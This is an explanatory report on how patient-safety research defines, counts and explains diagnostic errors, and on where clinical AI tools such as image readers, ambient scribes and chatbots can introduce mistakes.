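# Applying the Science of Diagnostic Error to AI Mistakes in Clinical Use

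## What counts as a diagnostic error, and where does AI enter?

A diagnostic error is a diagnosis that clinicians missed, made too late, got wrong or failed to communicate to the patient. Patient-safety researchers have studied for more than two decades how often these errors happen, why they happen and what prevents them. They developed their methods mainly by studying doctors, but software now does some of the same work. It reads X-rays, warns when patients are deteriorating, drafts consultation notes and answers questions from doctors and patients. To study the software's mistakes, researchers first have to decide what counts as a mistake, which clinicians and researchers have long disagreed about.

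### The diagnostic process

The word "diagnosis" means both a label and the work of arriving at it, and much of the argument over what counts as a diagnostic error comes from that double meaning. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* (Zwaan and Singh, 2015) describes a case that helps separate the two. A patient has a cough, flu-like symptoms and a temperature of 37.9°C, and physician A diagnoses uncomplicated influenza. On day 3 the patient returns with a fever of 38.9°C, physician B takes a chest X-ray, and the diagnosis changes to pneumonia.

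*Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a National Academies report by a US expert committee, gives the standard account of the diagnostic process. The process begins when the patient notices the cough and decides whether to seek care, before any doctor is involved. Physician A then gathers information by taking a history and examining the patient, and could also order tests or consult a colleague. From this A forms a working diagnosis, which may be a single disease or a list of candidates. New information starts the cycle again, as the higher fever and the X-ray do on day 3. Once only one or two candidates remain, the clinician checks whether the leading one accounts for the symptoms and explains it to the patient. Treatment can start before anyone is certain, and follow-up then provides more information. If the patient does not improve on an antibiotic, for example, the clinician reconsiders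 the diagnosis.

Each test in this cycle involves a series of steps, from choosing the test to acting on the result. The laboratory analysis in the middle is the step least prone to error. Clinicians more often err in choosing the test, misinterpret the result or fail to act on it.

### Five definitions

Did physician A make an error? That depends on the definition, and researchers have never agreed on one.

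Mark Graber and colleagues gave the earliest of the five definitions in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), a study of 100 cases. They count a diagnosis as an error if it was made late although enough information was available earlier, if a different diagnosis was made before the correct one, or if it was never made. Reviewers decide using later, more definitive information, and a case can count as an error even if nobody did anything wrong. A 2026 Swiss hospital study, *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, still adopts this definition, but the researchers counted "discrepancies", meaning changes of diagnosis between admission and discharge, partly because "error" suggests that someone was at fault.

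Schiff, Hasan and Kim (2009), in *Diagnostic error in medicine*, shifted the focus to process by defining a diagnostic error as "any mistake or failure in the diagnostic process" that ends in a wrong, missed or delayed diagnosis. The failure can occur at any stage from the patient's access to care through to follow-up. Schiff's group had earlier set out these stages in a checklist known as the DEER taxonomy.

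In 2014 Hardeep Singh, a patient-safety researcher in Houston, proposed defining diagnostic errors as missed opportunities to make the correct diagnosis, or to make it sooner, on the evidence available at the time. *Missed diagnostic opportunities and English general practice*, a study plan that Singh co-wrote, explains that Graber's earlier definition labels a case an error whether or not anything went wrong along the way. Singh's definition addresses this weakness by requiring evidence that someone could have acted differently. The cause of a missed opportunity may lie with a clinician, a team, the system or the patient.

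The National Academies committee returned to defining diagnostic error by outcome, this time from the patient's perspective. It defined an error as a failure to establish "an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem(s)" or to communicate that explanation to the patient. Including communication was new. The committee reasoned that a correct diagnosis does not help a patient who never hears it. It deliberately left "timely" undefined because a reasonable time ranges from minutes for some conditions to months for others.

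The most recent of the five comes from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which wanted wording that hospitals could use on a report form. AHRQ's *Common Formats for Event Reporting* says a "diagnostic safety event" occurs when there were missed opportunities to reach an accurate and timely diagnosis from the information that existed at the time, or when an accurate diagnosis was available but the patient was not told. This effectively combines Singh's definition with the second half of the National Academies' definition.

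Three versions of the pneumonia case show how these definitions differ. In the first, the pneumonia was already present on day 1, but an examination could not have detected it. In the second, the lungs had audible crackles, but physician A did not listen to the chest. In the third, the patient came only once, physician B correctly identified pneumonia on the X-ray after the patient had gone home, and nobody called to tell them.

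| Definition | No sign to find | Crackles not heard | Patient never told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graber and colleagues | Error | Error | No error |
| Schiff and colleagues | No error | Error | No error |
| Singh | No error | Error | No error |
| National Academies | Arguably an error | Error | Error |
| AHRQ | No error | Error | Error |

A few of these verdicts are debatable. Schiff's definition includes follow-up among the steps that can fail, so a reviewer might stretch it to cover the phone call that nobody made. The first version looks like an error under the National Academies' definition, because the explanation the patient received on day 1 was inaccurate. But the committee also accepted that a working diagnosis may be incomplete without being an error, and two days may not be a meaningful delay.

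Singh's test depends on a judgement of probability, although it looks the cleanest. Zwaan and Singh put a harder case to a panel of experts. A 48-year-old woman came to an emergency department with abdominal pain. The doctor considered a bowel obstruction and discussed it with her, and they agreed to try a constipation remedy first to spare her the radiation and cost of a CT scan. She came back the next day with an obstruction that needed surgery. Most of the panel said that whether this was an error depended on how likely the obstruction had looked on the first day. If it was likely, the scan was a day late, and if it was very unlikely, waiting was good practice. But reviewers estimate that likelihood after they have learned the answer, and hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a past decision as plainly wrong once its outcome is known, pushes their estimate up.

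### Error, harm and the near miss

None of the five definitions requires that the patient came to harm. Patients may recover despite a wrong diagnosis, and a death from disease doesn't mean the disease was misdiagnosed. Of the 100 cases of error that Graber and colleagues studied, ten involved no injury and 90 did, including 33 deaths. The 90% figure is a poor guide to errors in general, because early studies like this one used cases that had already come to somebody's attention, and people are more likely to notice harmful ones.

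"Near miss" has two meanings in this literature. The National Academies use it only for a failure in the diagnostic process that does not lead to a diagnostic error. In their example, a radiologist reports a chest X-ray as unremarkable, and a primary care clinician then notices a finding on the same film that needs follow-up. AHRQ, in a guide to the field's terminology, applies the term to any error that does no harm or is caught in time. In this report, a near miss is an error caught before it harmed the patient, which excludes errors that were harmless by luck.

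Some wrong diagnoses cannot be prevented, because the disease presents in an unusual way or the patient gives misleading information. Graber and colleagues called these "no-fault" errors and found that seven of their 100 cases had no other cause. The definitions of Schiff and Singh do not count such cases as errors, so two studies of the same hospital that used different definitions could report different error rates even if they agreed about every patient.

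Researchers also sort errors by whether someone failed to act or acted wrongly. An error of omission is a failure to do or recommend something needed, such as physician A's failure to listen to the chest. An error of commission is doing or recommending something inappropriate, such as prescribing an antibiotic for pneumonia the patient does not have. In medicine overall, harmful events tend to be errors of commission, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body. AHRQ notes that in diagnosis they are commonly errors of omission, such as a test that nobody ordered or a result that nobody interpreted properly. Omissions are harder to find because the record has no entry for something that was not done.

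Overdiagnosis, the correct detection of a disease that would never have troubled the patient, is separate from diagnostic error. It still matters when judging a diagnostic tool, because trying to miss fewer diagnoses usually means testing more, and Zwaan and Singh warn that more testing leads to false positives and unnecessary treatment.

### The AI tools and where they act

In early 2026, 72% of the doctors who answered the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) said they used at least one AI tool in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The tools affect quite different parts of the diagnostic process.

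**Image readers** are used at the testing step to mark suspected abnormalities on X-rays, scans or photographs of the skin and retina. *Meeting the Moment*, a National Academy of Medicine paper on AI in diagnosis, distinguishes assistive tools, which leave a clinician some part in the decision, from autonomous ones, which do not. IDx-DR, which diagnoses diabetic eye disease, is autonomous. An image reader working on physician B's X-ray could miss a patch of pneumonia, or mark a harmless shadow and lead to unnecessary scans and drugs. In the American Medical Association's survey, 17% of doctors reported using AI for "assistive diagnosis", a label broad enough to include other kinds of tool.

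**Decision support in the record** acts mainly at the assessment step, computing a risk or a suggestion from data already in the patient's electronic file. Alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are a common form. They matter for the patient in the example because pneumonia can lead to sepsis. *Meeting the Moment* describes two such systems that detect signs of sepsis as much as 12 to 48 hours earlier than traditional methods, but also reports serious concerns about whether such tools work reliably in new places. Staff can see a false alarm, but if the alert never fires while the patient gets worse, they have nothing to question.

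**Ambient scribes** listen to the consultation and draft the clinical note, so their errors affect the written record of the history and examination. If a patient tells physician A about being short of breath on the stairs, a faulty draft might leave that out, or might state that the lungs were clear when A never listened to them. Neither error need cause harm on day 1, because A was in the room, but either can on day 3, when physician B reads the note and takes it for A's findings. The American Medical Association's survey has no figure for scribes alone. The closest is the 28% of doctors who use AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes. The same share use it to summarise charts, where an omission could cause the same kind of harm.

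**AI assistants for clinicians** answer questions in writing. Most run on large language models (LLMs), which are systems trained on text. They can affect the assessment and the choice of treatment. If physician A described the symptoms to an assistant, it might suggest influenza and never mention pneumonia, or recommend a drug that is unsafe for this patient. The best evidence on their use concerns OpenEvidence, a popular US platform. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports on an October 2026 study of 950,000 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and users sent about 270 million queries over that period.

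Only 13.9% of those queries concerned diagnosis. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of the study, reports that 33.1% concerned treatment and that three of the study's authors work for the company. The definitions above therefore leave out much of what can go wrong with an assistant. A wrong dose for a correctly diagnosed pneumonia is a treatment error, which medicine has traditionally classified separately. Clinicians also often ask about fields outside their specialty, where they are less able to spot a bad answer. The study did not measure how accurate the answers were.

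**Chatbots for patients** can affect the start of the diagnostic process, when a person decides whether to see a doctor, and the end, when a result comes back. A wrong output might reassure the feverish patient on day 3 that influenza takes a week to pass. In a poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation, 32% of adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). A later KFF poll put use at least once a month at 29%, up from 17% in 2024 (ABC News, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, 2026). People's reasons include making their own diagnoses and learning more about lab results, according to a Pew Research Center report (Yam, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026).

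Doctors often don't hear about their patients' use of AI. In the American Medical Association's survey, 30% of doctors thought most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said most of their patients told them so, and 29% had never had a patient mention it. If the patient doesn't mention a chatbot, a clinician who later reviews the case would find no sign of it in the record.

### A machine's opinion as evidence

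The definitions of Schiff, Singh and AHRQ all depend on what people did with the information they had. They work well enough for a laboratory analyser, which supplies a number for the clinician to interpret. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that AI tools are different because they supply the interpretation, which then becomes part of the clinician's own decision.

In an experiment reported in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), emergency physicians read chest X-rays for signs of a collapsed lung and then saw an AI reader's output. In the subtle cases they had first missed, the AI's alert led them to order a CT scan about two-thirds of the time. Every AI output was correct, so the experiment doesn't show how the physicians would have responded to a wrong one.

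Suppose image-reading software reports physician B's X-ray as clear. B notices a faint shadow, defers to the software and sends the patient home. Under Singh's definition, whether this is an error depends on whether the available evidence allowed the correct diagnosis, and the X-ray did. But the software's report was also part of that evidence, and if the tool is usually right, a reviewer could fairly conclude that B had good reason to trust it. If the software instead marks the pneumonia and B dismisses the mark, the missed opportunity is more obvious than it would have been without the software, because the correct answer was on the screen. In both cases, the tool changes the standard by which reviewers judge the doctor.

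If physician B relies on the faulty scribe note and misses the pneumonia, reviewers can record a missed opportunity and attribute it to the system, as Singh's definition allows. If B asks about breathlessness again and gets the diagnosis right, there is no diagnostic error under any of the five definitions, even though the note was just as wrong. An AI output can therefore be wrong without leading to a diagnostic error, and a hospital that records only diagnostic errors will not learn about the faulty notes that its doctors happened to correct.

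Chatbots fit these definitions worst, because when a patient stays home on a chatbot's advice, no clinician has any evidence to misread. Schiff's definition might cover the case as a failure of timely access to care, and the National Academies' might cover it because the patient received no accurate explanation in time. Singh's allows for missed opportunities that patients cause, but applying it here would treat the patient who followed the advice as the cause.

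## How does medicine count diagnostic errors?

Hospitals do not routinely count diagnostic errors. Staff usually notice a fall or a wrong dose soon after it happens, but a pneumonia mistaken for influenza often goes undiscovered. Researchers therefore look for later signs of error, such as an unexpected autopsy finding, a return visit or a lawsuit. Each method detects only the errors that leave one kind of sign, which is one reason why published rates for hospital patients range from 0.7% to 15%.

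### Autopsy

In an autopsy, a pathologist examines the body and compares the findings with the diagnosis the patient had when alive. Autopsies are a strong reference standard because the pathologist can see a clot or a tumour that the clinicians could only infer. They were the source of an early and much-repeated US figure of 40,000 to 80,000 deaths a year from diagnostic errors in hospitals. David Newman-Toker, a neurologist at Johns Hopkins University who led several of the larger estimates of diagnostic error, recounts this in *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?* (2025).

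Autopsies miss every error the patient survived. Doctors and families also decide which deaths to investigate, so the cases are not a random sample. Finding undiagnosed pneumonia at autopsy establishes an error under Graber's definition but not under Singh's, because it does not show that anyone could have detected the pneumonia earlier.

### Chart review

Most estimates depend at some point on chart review, in which clinicians read patient records afterwards and judge whether an error occurred. To make those judgements more uniform, Singh's group developed the Revised Safer Dx Instrument, a list of 13 statements that the reviewer rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The first twelve each concern one aspect of the diagnostic process and prepare the reviewer for item 13, an overall judgement on whether there was a missed opportunity to make the diagnosis. Reviewers do not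 add up the first twelve scores.

Marx, Hofmann and colleagues used the instrument at five Swiss hospitals (*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, 2026). A rating of 5 or more on item 13 counted as an error, 3 or 4 as "unsure", and 1 or 2 as no error. Two internists read each record independently and in chronological order, to limit hindsight bias, and senior colleagues helped settle disagreements and unsure cases. Even with these steps, each rating is still one doctor's overall impression of another doctor's work.

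Reviewers also see only what was written in the chart. If physician A never listened to the patient's chest, the chart won't mention crackles. Newman-Toker cites a study by Schwartz and colleagues, who sent actors posing as patients into general medicine clinics and so knew what the correct care would have been. The charts revealed only 5% of the costs of inappropriate tests and treatments. At two emergency departments, an academic group compared reviewing triggered charts afterwards with following patients forward and telephoning them. Following patients found 18 times as many harmful diagnostic events in one comparison and 27 times as many deaths from misdiagnosis in another.

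Common, harmless conditions are especially easy to miss this way. One example is benign paroxysmal positional vertigo, which causes brief spells of dizziness when the head moves. In a recent trial, doctors misdiagnosed more than 90% of the patients who had it. Newman-Toker estimates that there could easily be five million such errors a year in the United States, most of them uncounted because the charts lack the relevant evidence.

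Ambient scribes add to the problem because reviewers judge the consultation from a record the software drafted, and a faulty draft can make a wrong diagnosis look justified.

### Triggers

Reading charts at random is slow when most contain no error. To narrow the search, a computer can apply a rule, called a trigger, to electronic records to find patterns that often follow an error, such as an emergency patient who goes home and returns within days to be admitted to intensive care. Clinicians then review the selected charts. A trigger for unplanned returns would select the patient whose influenza turned into pneumonia on day 3, but it would miss a patient who recovered at home despite the wrong diagnosis, or one who went to a different hospital the second time.

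The number of diagnostic errors found depends heavily on the rules used to look for them. The Global Trigger Tool, a widely used set of rules, looks for medical harm of all kinds. In *Adverse diagnostic events in hospitalised patients*, Dalal, Plombon and colleagues cite a study of 11 hospitals in which the tool found nearly 1,000 harmful events, only ten of them diagnostic errors.

Triggers also distort the rate, because they select patients for whom something has gone badly. Dalal's team, at a large academic hospital in Boston, corrected for this by sampling four groups of patients at different rates and weighting the results. The table shows the calculation, reconstructed from the study's published sampling percentages.

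| Group | Eligible cases | Charts read | Harmful errors found | Errors after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to intensive care | 130 | 130 | 37 | 37 |
| Died within 90 days | about 366 | 141 | 18 | about 47 |
| Complex clinical events | about 4,257 | 298 | 23 | about 329 |
| None of these | about 4,394 | 106 | 6 | about 249 |

The weighted total is about 661 harmful errors in 9,147 cases, or 7.2%. Without the weighting, the 84 errors in 675 charts would have given 12.4%. Each low-risk chart (last row) stands for about 41 patients, so the six with harmful errors account for more than a third of the estimate, and one more or one fewer would move the overall rate by almost half a percentage point. This helps explain the wide confidence interval, from 4.7% to 9.8%.

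### SPADE

Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error, or SPADE, looks for diagnostic errors without chart review. Researchers choose a symptom and a dangerous disease that can cause it, such as dizziness and stroke, and search billing or admissions data for people who had the symptom and then the disease. If someone leaves an emergency department with a diagnosis of harmless dizziness and has a stroke a week later, clinicians may well have missed a stroke at the first visit.

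But some patients would have had a stroke in that period anyway, so the method needs a comparison group. In an invented example, 40 of 10,000 patients sent home with dizziness are in hospital with a stroke within 30 days, compared with 10 of 10,000 similar patients who came in with an unrelated problem. The difference, 30, is the estimated number of missed strokes. Newman-Toker favours the method partly because no reviewer has to decide whether the first doctor should have known.

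The analysis cannot show which 30 of the 40 patients were misdiagnosed, or what went wrong. It works only for pairs that somebody has thought to test, and only when the missed disease is serious enough to produce a later record. A patient who dies at home may never appear in hospital data, and inaccurate diagnosis codes can create a false excess or hide a real one.

### Claims and reports

Malpractice claims include detailed records of what happened, but they cover only a tiny, unrepresentative fraction of errors. In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, only 1.5% of injuries caused by negligence led to litigation, according to the supplement to Newman-Toker's *Burden of Serious Harms from Diagnostic Error in the USA* (2023). Severe injuries are more likely to lead to a claim, and legal expectations seem to matter too. Stroke and heart attack are about equally common, and doctors miss stroke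 roughly ten times as often, yet stroke leads to only about 1.5 times as many claims. The supplement suggests that courts may expect more accuracy in diagnosing heart attacks.

Doctors can report errors themselves if they learn of them. Physician A may never hear that the influenza patient came back and saw someone else. AHRQ's review of the research lists three common deterrents to reporting: lack of time, complicated reporting systems and no feedback afterwards. Patients know things that no chart contains, including whether anyone told them the diagnosis and whether another hospital later changed it. Patient surveys are therefore the natural way to find failures of communication, which the National Academies and AHRQ definitions count as errors. But patients and clinicians do not always agree on what an error is, so someone still has to check the reports.

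### How well do reviewers agree?

Many of these methods rely on reviewers to judge from a patient's chart whether an error occurred, so it matters whether two reviewers would reach the same judgment. The percentage of charts on which they agree can be misleading. For example, if two reviewers read the same 100 charts, each flags eight as errors, and they agree on 92, then they flagged only four of the same charts.

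| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer flags** | 4 | 4 |
| **First reviewer does not flag** | 4 | 88 |

They agree mostly about charts in which neither saw a problem. Of the eight charts that each reviewer flagged, the other flagged only half.

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that adjusts for agreement by luck. If both reviewers had scattered their eight flags at random, they would both flag a given chart with probability 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064, and both pass it with probability 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.8464. They would therefore agree on about 85.3% of charts without reading any of them. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond that level by the most they could have achieved:

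kappa = (0.92 − 0.8528) ÷ (1 − 0.8528) = 0.0672 ÷ 0.1472 ≈ 0.46

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean no better than chance, so these reviewers got a little under halfway.

Some statisticians think kappa is too harsh when errors are rare, and prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For two reviewers who each flag 8% of charts, AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2 × 0.08 × 0.92, or about 15%, which gives the same 100 charts an AC1 of 0.91. In real data, Marx and colleagues report 86% agreement between their two reviewers, with a kappa of 0.43 and an AC1 of 0.84. Values above 0.8 usually count as almost perfect agreement. They consider AC1 more appropriate than kappa for rare outcomes.

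That label is too generous for a study that counts errors. The two Swiss reviewers independently agreed on an error in only 18 of 347 patients. They disagreed about 48 others and, after discussion, counted 32 of those as errors. (The study reports a final total of 52 patients, two more than the sum of these counts.) If the study had counted only the errors that both reviewers found independently, the rate would have been about 5% instead of 15%. In the invented example, the rate is 4% if both reviewers must flag a chart and 12% if one is enough.

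Agreement looks stronger after reviewers discuss their verdicts. In the Boston study, kappa was 0.52 between individual reviewers and 0.87 between their agreed verdict and an expert panel's. But the panel had seen the reviewers' forms, so the second figure does not measure independent agreement. Even perfect agreement would not prove that the verdicts were right, because everyone read the same chart.

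### The main estimates

The standard estimate of diagnostic error among US outpatients is 5.08%, or about 12 million adults a year. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that Singh and colleagues derived it from three large observational cohorts, and AHRQ adds that about half of these errors were potentially harmful. Since 12 million is 5.08% of roughly 236 million, about the number of adults in the country, the figure is a share of adults per year rather than of visits or diagnoses.

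The best-known figures for emergency departments come from a systematic review that AHRQ commissioned from Newman-Toker's group and published in December 2022. According to *Framing diagnostic error*, the review estimated that 5.7% of emergency visits involve a diagnostic error, or about 7 million patients a year, and that 0.3% of visits lead to preventable serious harm. Newman-Toker now puts the error rate at 5.2% (confidence interval 3.6% to 8.0%).

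Emergency physicians objected strongly, and the American College of Emergency Physicians and other professional bodies wrote to AHRQ in protest. The review based its overall rates on three small studies from Canada, Spain and Switzerland, with fewer than 2,000 patients between them, and extrapolated those rates to about 130 million American visits. Critics pointed out that the estimate of deaths was based on a single death among about 500 Canadian patients. They also argued that an emergency doctor's job is to find and treat immediate threats to life, often before a final diagnosis is possible, so a later change of diagnosis doesn't necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake.

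The criticism of the sample most weakens the death estimate, because nobody can derive a reliable national total from one event. The overall error rate is more plausible because it resembles the rates other researchers have found in primary care and on hospital wards. The objection about changed diagnoses is stronger under Singh's definition than under Graber's.

Estimates vary most for hospital inpatients. *Prevalence of harmful diagnostic errors in hospitalised adults* (Gunderson et al., 2020) pooled 22 studies with 80,026 patients and found 760 harmful diagnostic errors, a pooled rate of 0.7% (95% confidence interval 0.5% to 1.1%). Rates in the individual studies ranged from 0.1% to 2.7%. In almost all of them, nurses screened charts for signs of harm from medical care, then doctors read the selected charts and sorted each harmful event into a category such as surgery, medication or diagnosis.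 Errors that did no visible harm were therefore not counted, and an error that led to a surgical complication might be classified under surgery. The sorting step alone accounted for about half of the variation between studies. Gunderson and colleagues describe their result as a minimum.

The two recent studies looked for diagnostic errors directly and found far more. Marx and colleagues reviewed Swiss internal medicine patients in random order and found at least one error in 52 of 347, or 15% (11.6% to 19.1%). Dalal and colleagues found 7.2% on general medicine wards in Boston. Marx's team suggests that its broader definition and review process may explain the difference. But the Boston figure includes only errors that caused harm, while the Swiss figure includes all errors.

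A fairer comparison separates harmful errors from errors of any kind. Harmful errors affected 43 of the 347 Swiss patients, or 12%, compared with 7.2% in Boston. For errors of any kind, BMJ Group's press summary, *Most preventable, underscoring need for new approaches to surveillance, say researchers*, gives the Boston counts in each group of patients. Weighting those counts as in the table above produces a rate of roughly 19%. The Boston reviewers apparently found errors more often than the Swiss reviewers did but judged fewer than half of them harmful, whereas the Swiss reviewers saw harm in 83% of their patients with errors.

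Part of the difference may come from what counts as harm. The Swiss study's mildest category included inconvenience and dissatisfaction, although the rate is still 10% without the eight patients in that category. The Boston study also excluded stays of more than 21 days. In the Swiss study, patients with an error stayed a median of 12.5 days, compared with five days for the others, so excluding long stays could remove a disproportionate number of errors.

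### How Newman-Toker's 795,000 is built

The most widely quoted figure of all is that 795,000 Americans die or suffer permanent disability each year because of a misdiagnosis. Nobody counted these people. The number is the result of a calculation in the main text of *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, by Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), which begins with diseases instead of hospitals or clinics. For each disease the researchers multiplied three quantities:

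new cases per year × share missed or delayed × share of those errors that cause serious harm

According to hospital data, about 952,000 strokes occur each year, and clinical studies suggest that doctors initially miss 17.5% of them, or about 166,000. The published figures imply that a little over 56% of these errors cause death or permanent disability, which is about 94,000 people. Heart attacks are more common than strokes, but doctors miss only 1.5% of them, so the same calculation gives about 10,000 people who die or are permanently disabled.

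The team did this for 15 diseases, five each from three categories (vascular events, infections and cancers). It had no specific error rates for the other diseases in each category, so it applied the average for that category's five. In earlier clinical studies, the three categories together accounted for 75.8% of serious harms from misdiagnosis, so the team finally divided its total by 0.758 to include all other diseases.

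| Part of the estimate | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|
| 15 diseases with their own error rates | 403,000 |
| Other vascular events, infections and cancers | 200,000 |
| All other diseases | 192,000 |
| Total | 795,000 |

About half of the total therefore comes from diseases whose error rates researchers had studied individually. Simulations that varied the inputs within their likely limits gave a range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. The team split the total into 371,000 deaths and 424,000 disabilities by assuming that 46.7% of serious harms are deaths.

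The harm rates for common infections and stroke affect the total number of people harmed the most. The estimate for sepsis is especially uncertain because studies put the share of cases that doctors miss between 2.8% and 20.6%, which gives an estimated 23,000 to 165,000 people harmed. Setting any one of the most influential harm rates to its lowest plausible value still leaves the total above 500,000.

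The total also depends on which hospital diagnoses are counted. The main analysis includes the principal diagnosis and the first secondary one on each discharge record. Counting only principal diagnoses lowers the total by about 30%, to 549,000. Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023), in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, consider this lower number closer to the truth. They reason that a missed diagnosis that killed or disabled a patient would usually appear as the principal one, and that American hospitals have financial reasons to record many secondary diagnoses.

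Their most serious criticism concerns the third quantity in the multiplication, which is how often a missed case causes serious harm. Few studies report this for particular diseases, so Newman-Toker's team started from one general rate, 30.8%, and adjusted it up or down for each disease according to how often malpractice claims involved serious injury. The general rate came from five studies, which together found 374 serious harms among 1,216 errors. Two of these were surveys that asked doctors to recall an error, including Schiff's from 2009, and doctors are more likely to remember errors that caused serious harm. Two more used triggers that were more likely to pick out patients who came to harm. The fifth relied on voluntary reports, which may have missed serious cases. The general rate enters every calculation, so if the true rate were 20%, the total estimate would drop to roughly 516,000.

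In their editorial, Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues also question the word "because". A patient may have had a missed diagnosis and died without the missed diagnosis causing the death. Showing that it did would require a comparison with similar patients who were diagnosed correctly. They prefer to say that diagnostic errors contributed to the harm, but still conclude that the problem would be very large even at half a million people a year.

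Newman-Toker and colleagues checked their result against estimates built up from hospitals, emergency departments and clinics, which gave 855,000, with a range of 490,000 to 1,659,000. This provides some support for their result, but the support is weaker because one of the record reviews behind the 30.8% also contributed to the hospital figures.

### Why the figures differ

| Source | What it counts | Out of | Result |
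|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Any error | US adults in a year | 5.08% |
| AHRQ emergency review | Any error | Emergency visits | 5.7% |
| Gunderson and colleagues | Harmful errors | Hospital admissions | 0.7% |
| Marx and colleagues | Any error | Internal medicine inpatients | 15% |
| Dalal and colleagues | Harmful errors | General medicine inpatients | 7.2% |
| Newman-Toker and colleagues | Deaths and permanent disabilities | US population in a year | 795,000 |

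The choice of population can change the rate of harm fiftyfold without changing the number of people harmed. In Newman-Toker's calculation, 4.4% of patients with a dangerous vascular event, infection or cancer suffer serious harm from misdiagnosis. Serious harm occurs in about 0.08% of all visits to a doctor or hospital, because most visits involve no dangerous disease. The mix of symptoms also affects the error rate. Emergency doctors miss stroke about 14 times as often when it causes dizziness as when it causes weakness, so two equally careful hospitals could report quite different rates.

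Researchers also have to decide how late a diagnosis must be before it counts as an error. This choice can change both the error rate and the share of errors that cause serious harm, even if the patients and their outcomes are the same. In Newman-Toker's cancer example, when studies include even delays of less than a month, more than half of patients may have had a diagnostic error, but fewer than 1% of those errors cause serious harm. When only delays of more than six months count, fewer than 10% of patients have had an error, and a quarter to a half or more of those errors cause serious harm.

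Every study needs a later answer to judge the first diagnosis against. A pathologist's findings are more reliable than a discharge diagnosis, and some patients leave hospital without a clear diagnosis at all. The Swiss reviewers could still find a missed opportunity in such cases, but a study that compared admission and discharge diagnoses would have overlooked it. The extent of follow-up also limits which errors a study can find. Dalal's team looked up to 90 days after admission when a case was uncertain, while Marx's team could see only records from its own hospital network. If a patient gets the right diagnosis elsewhere, the first hospital's error rate looks lower than it was.

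Most of these studies also count only missed or late diagnoses. Newman-Toker's figure of 795,000, for example, leaves out people who were treated for a disease they did not have. By that measure, an AI tool that flags nearly everything would look excellent compared with doctors. Comparisons can also mislead when the denominators differ. An AI assistant's 5% error rate on difficult vignettes is not equivalent to Singh's 5%, because most of the 236 million adults in that figure had no difficult diagnosis that year.

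Newman-Toker would stop using chart review to judge which errors were preventable, because reviewers are so inconsistent about it. He proposes tracking deaths and serious disabilities, which are much easier to define, and calling a harm preventable if its rate falls after a hospital changes something. In his main example, the share of heart attacks that doctors miss fell to between 1% and 2% after hospitals adopted better blood tests and standard procedures for chest pain, with regulators and payers monitoring the results.

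## How does medicine explain a missed diagnosis?

To decide what to change, a hospital needs to know why doctors miss a disease, not just how often. Some explanations concern the doctor's thinking and others the doctor's working conditions, and researchers disagree about how much weight each deserves. Before considering either kind, an investigator usually tries to find the step at which the diagnosis went wrong.

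### The DEER taxonomy

DEER stands for Diagnostic Error Evaluation and Research, the project in which Gordon Schiff's group drew up the checklist. The checklist divides the diagnostic process into seven steps, and clinicians could have missed the pneumonia in the running example at any of them.

| Step | How the pneumonia could be missed |
|---|---|
| Access and presentation | The patient cannot get an appointment for a week |
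| History | Physician A does not ask about breathlessness |
| Physical examination | A does not listen to the chest |
| Testing | Nobody orders an X-ray, or someone misreads it |
| Assessment | A hears crackles but puts them down to influenza |
| Referral | A asks for a specialist's opinion, which comes too late |
| Follow-up | Nobody tells the patient the result |

Schiff and colleagues used these steps to sort 583 errors that doctors described in a short written survey. The team handed out the survey at 20 hospital teaching sessions across the United States and posted it to staff at two institutions. Testing accounted for 44% of the errors, assessment for 32%, and history-taking and physical examination for about 10% each. The doctors chose which errors to describe, and a doctor is more likely to find out about an overlooked test result than about a question nobody asked, so these shares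 may not hold for errors in general.

The taxonomy shows where a failure occurred but not why. Physician A may have skipped the chest examination because the clinic was running an hour late, or because influenza seemed so obvious that there was no point in listening to the chest. Both cases go under "physical examination", although a hospital would need to respond to them quite differently.

### Graber's 100 cases

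For the 2005 study *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Mark Graber's team looked for the causes of 100 errors by reading the records and, where possible, interviewing the doctors involved. They called a cause cognitive if it involved the clinician's knowledge, information-gathering or reasoning, and system-related if it involved equipment or how the organisation worked.

Seven of the 100 cases were purely "no-fault" errors, with neither cognitive nor system-related causes. In the other 93, the team identified 548 cognitive or system-related factors, an average of 5.9 per case. Cognitive factors contributed to 74 cases and system-related factors to 65, so 46 cases involved both. The most common system-related problems concerned policies and procedures, inefficient processes, teamwork and communication. The single most common cause was premature closure, in which the doctor stops considering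 reasonable alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis. Lack of knowledge was an uncommon cause.

*Root cause analysis of cases involving diagnosis* (Graber, Castro and colleagues, 2024), a later guide for hospitals, divides the cognitive causes into faulty knowledge (3%), missing or misread information (14%) and faulty synthesis (83%), in which the doctor had the facts but put them together wrongly. The guide presents these figures as shares of cases, but they are more likely to be shares of the cognitive factors, since they add up to exactly 100% and most cases had several causes.

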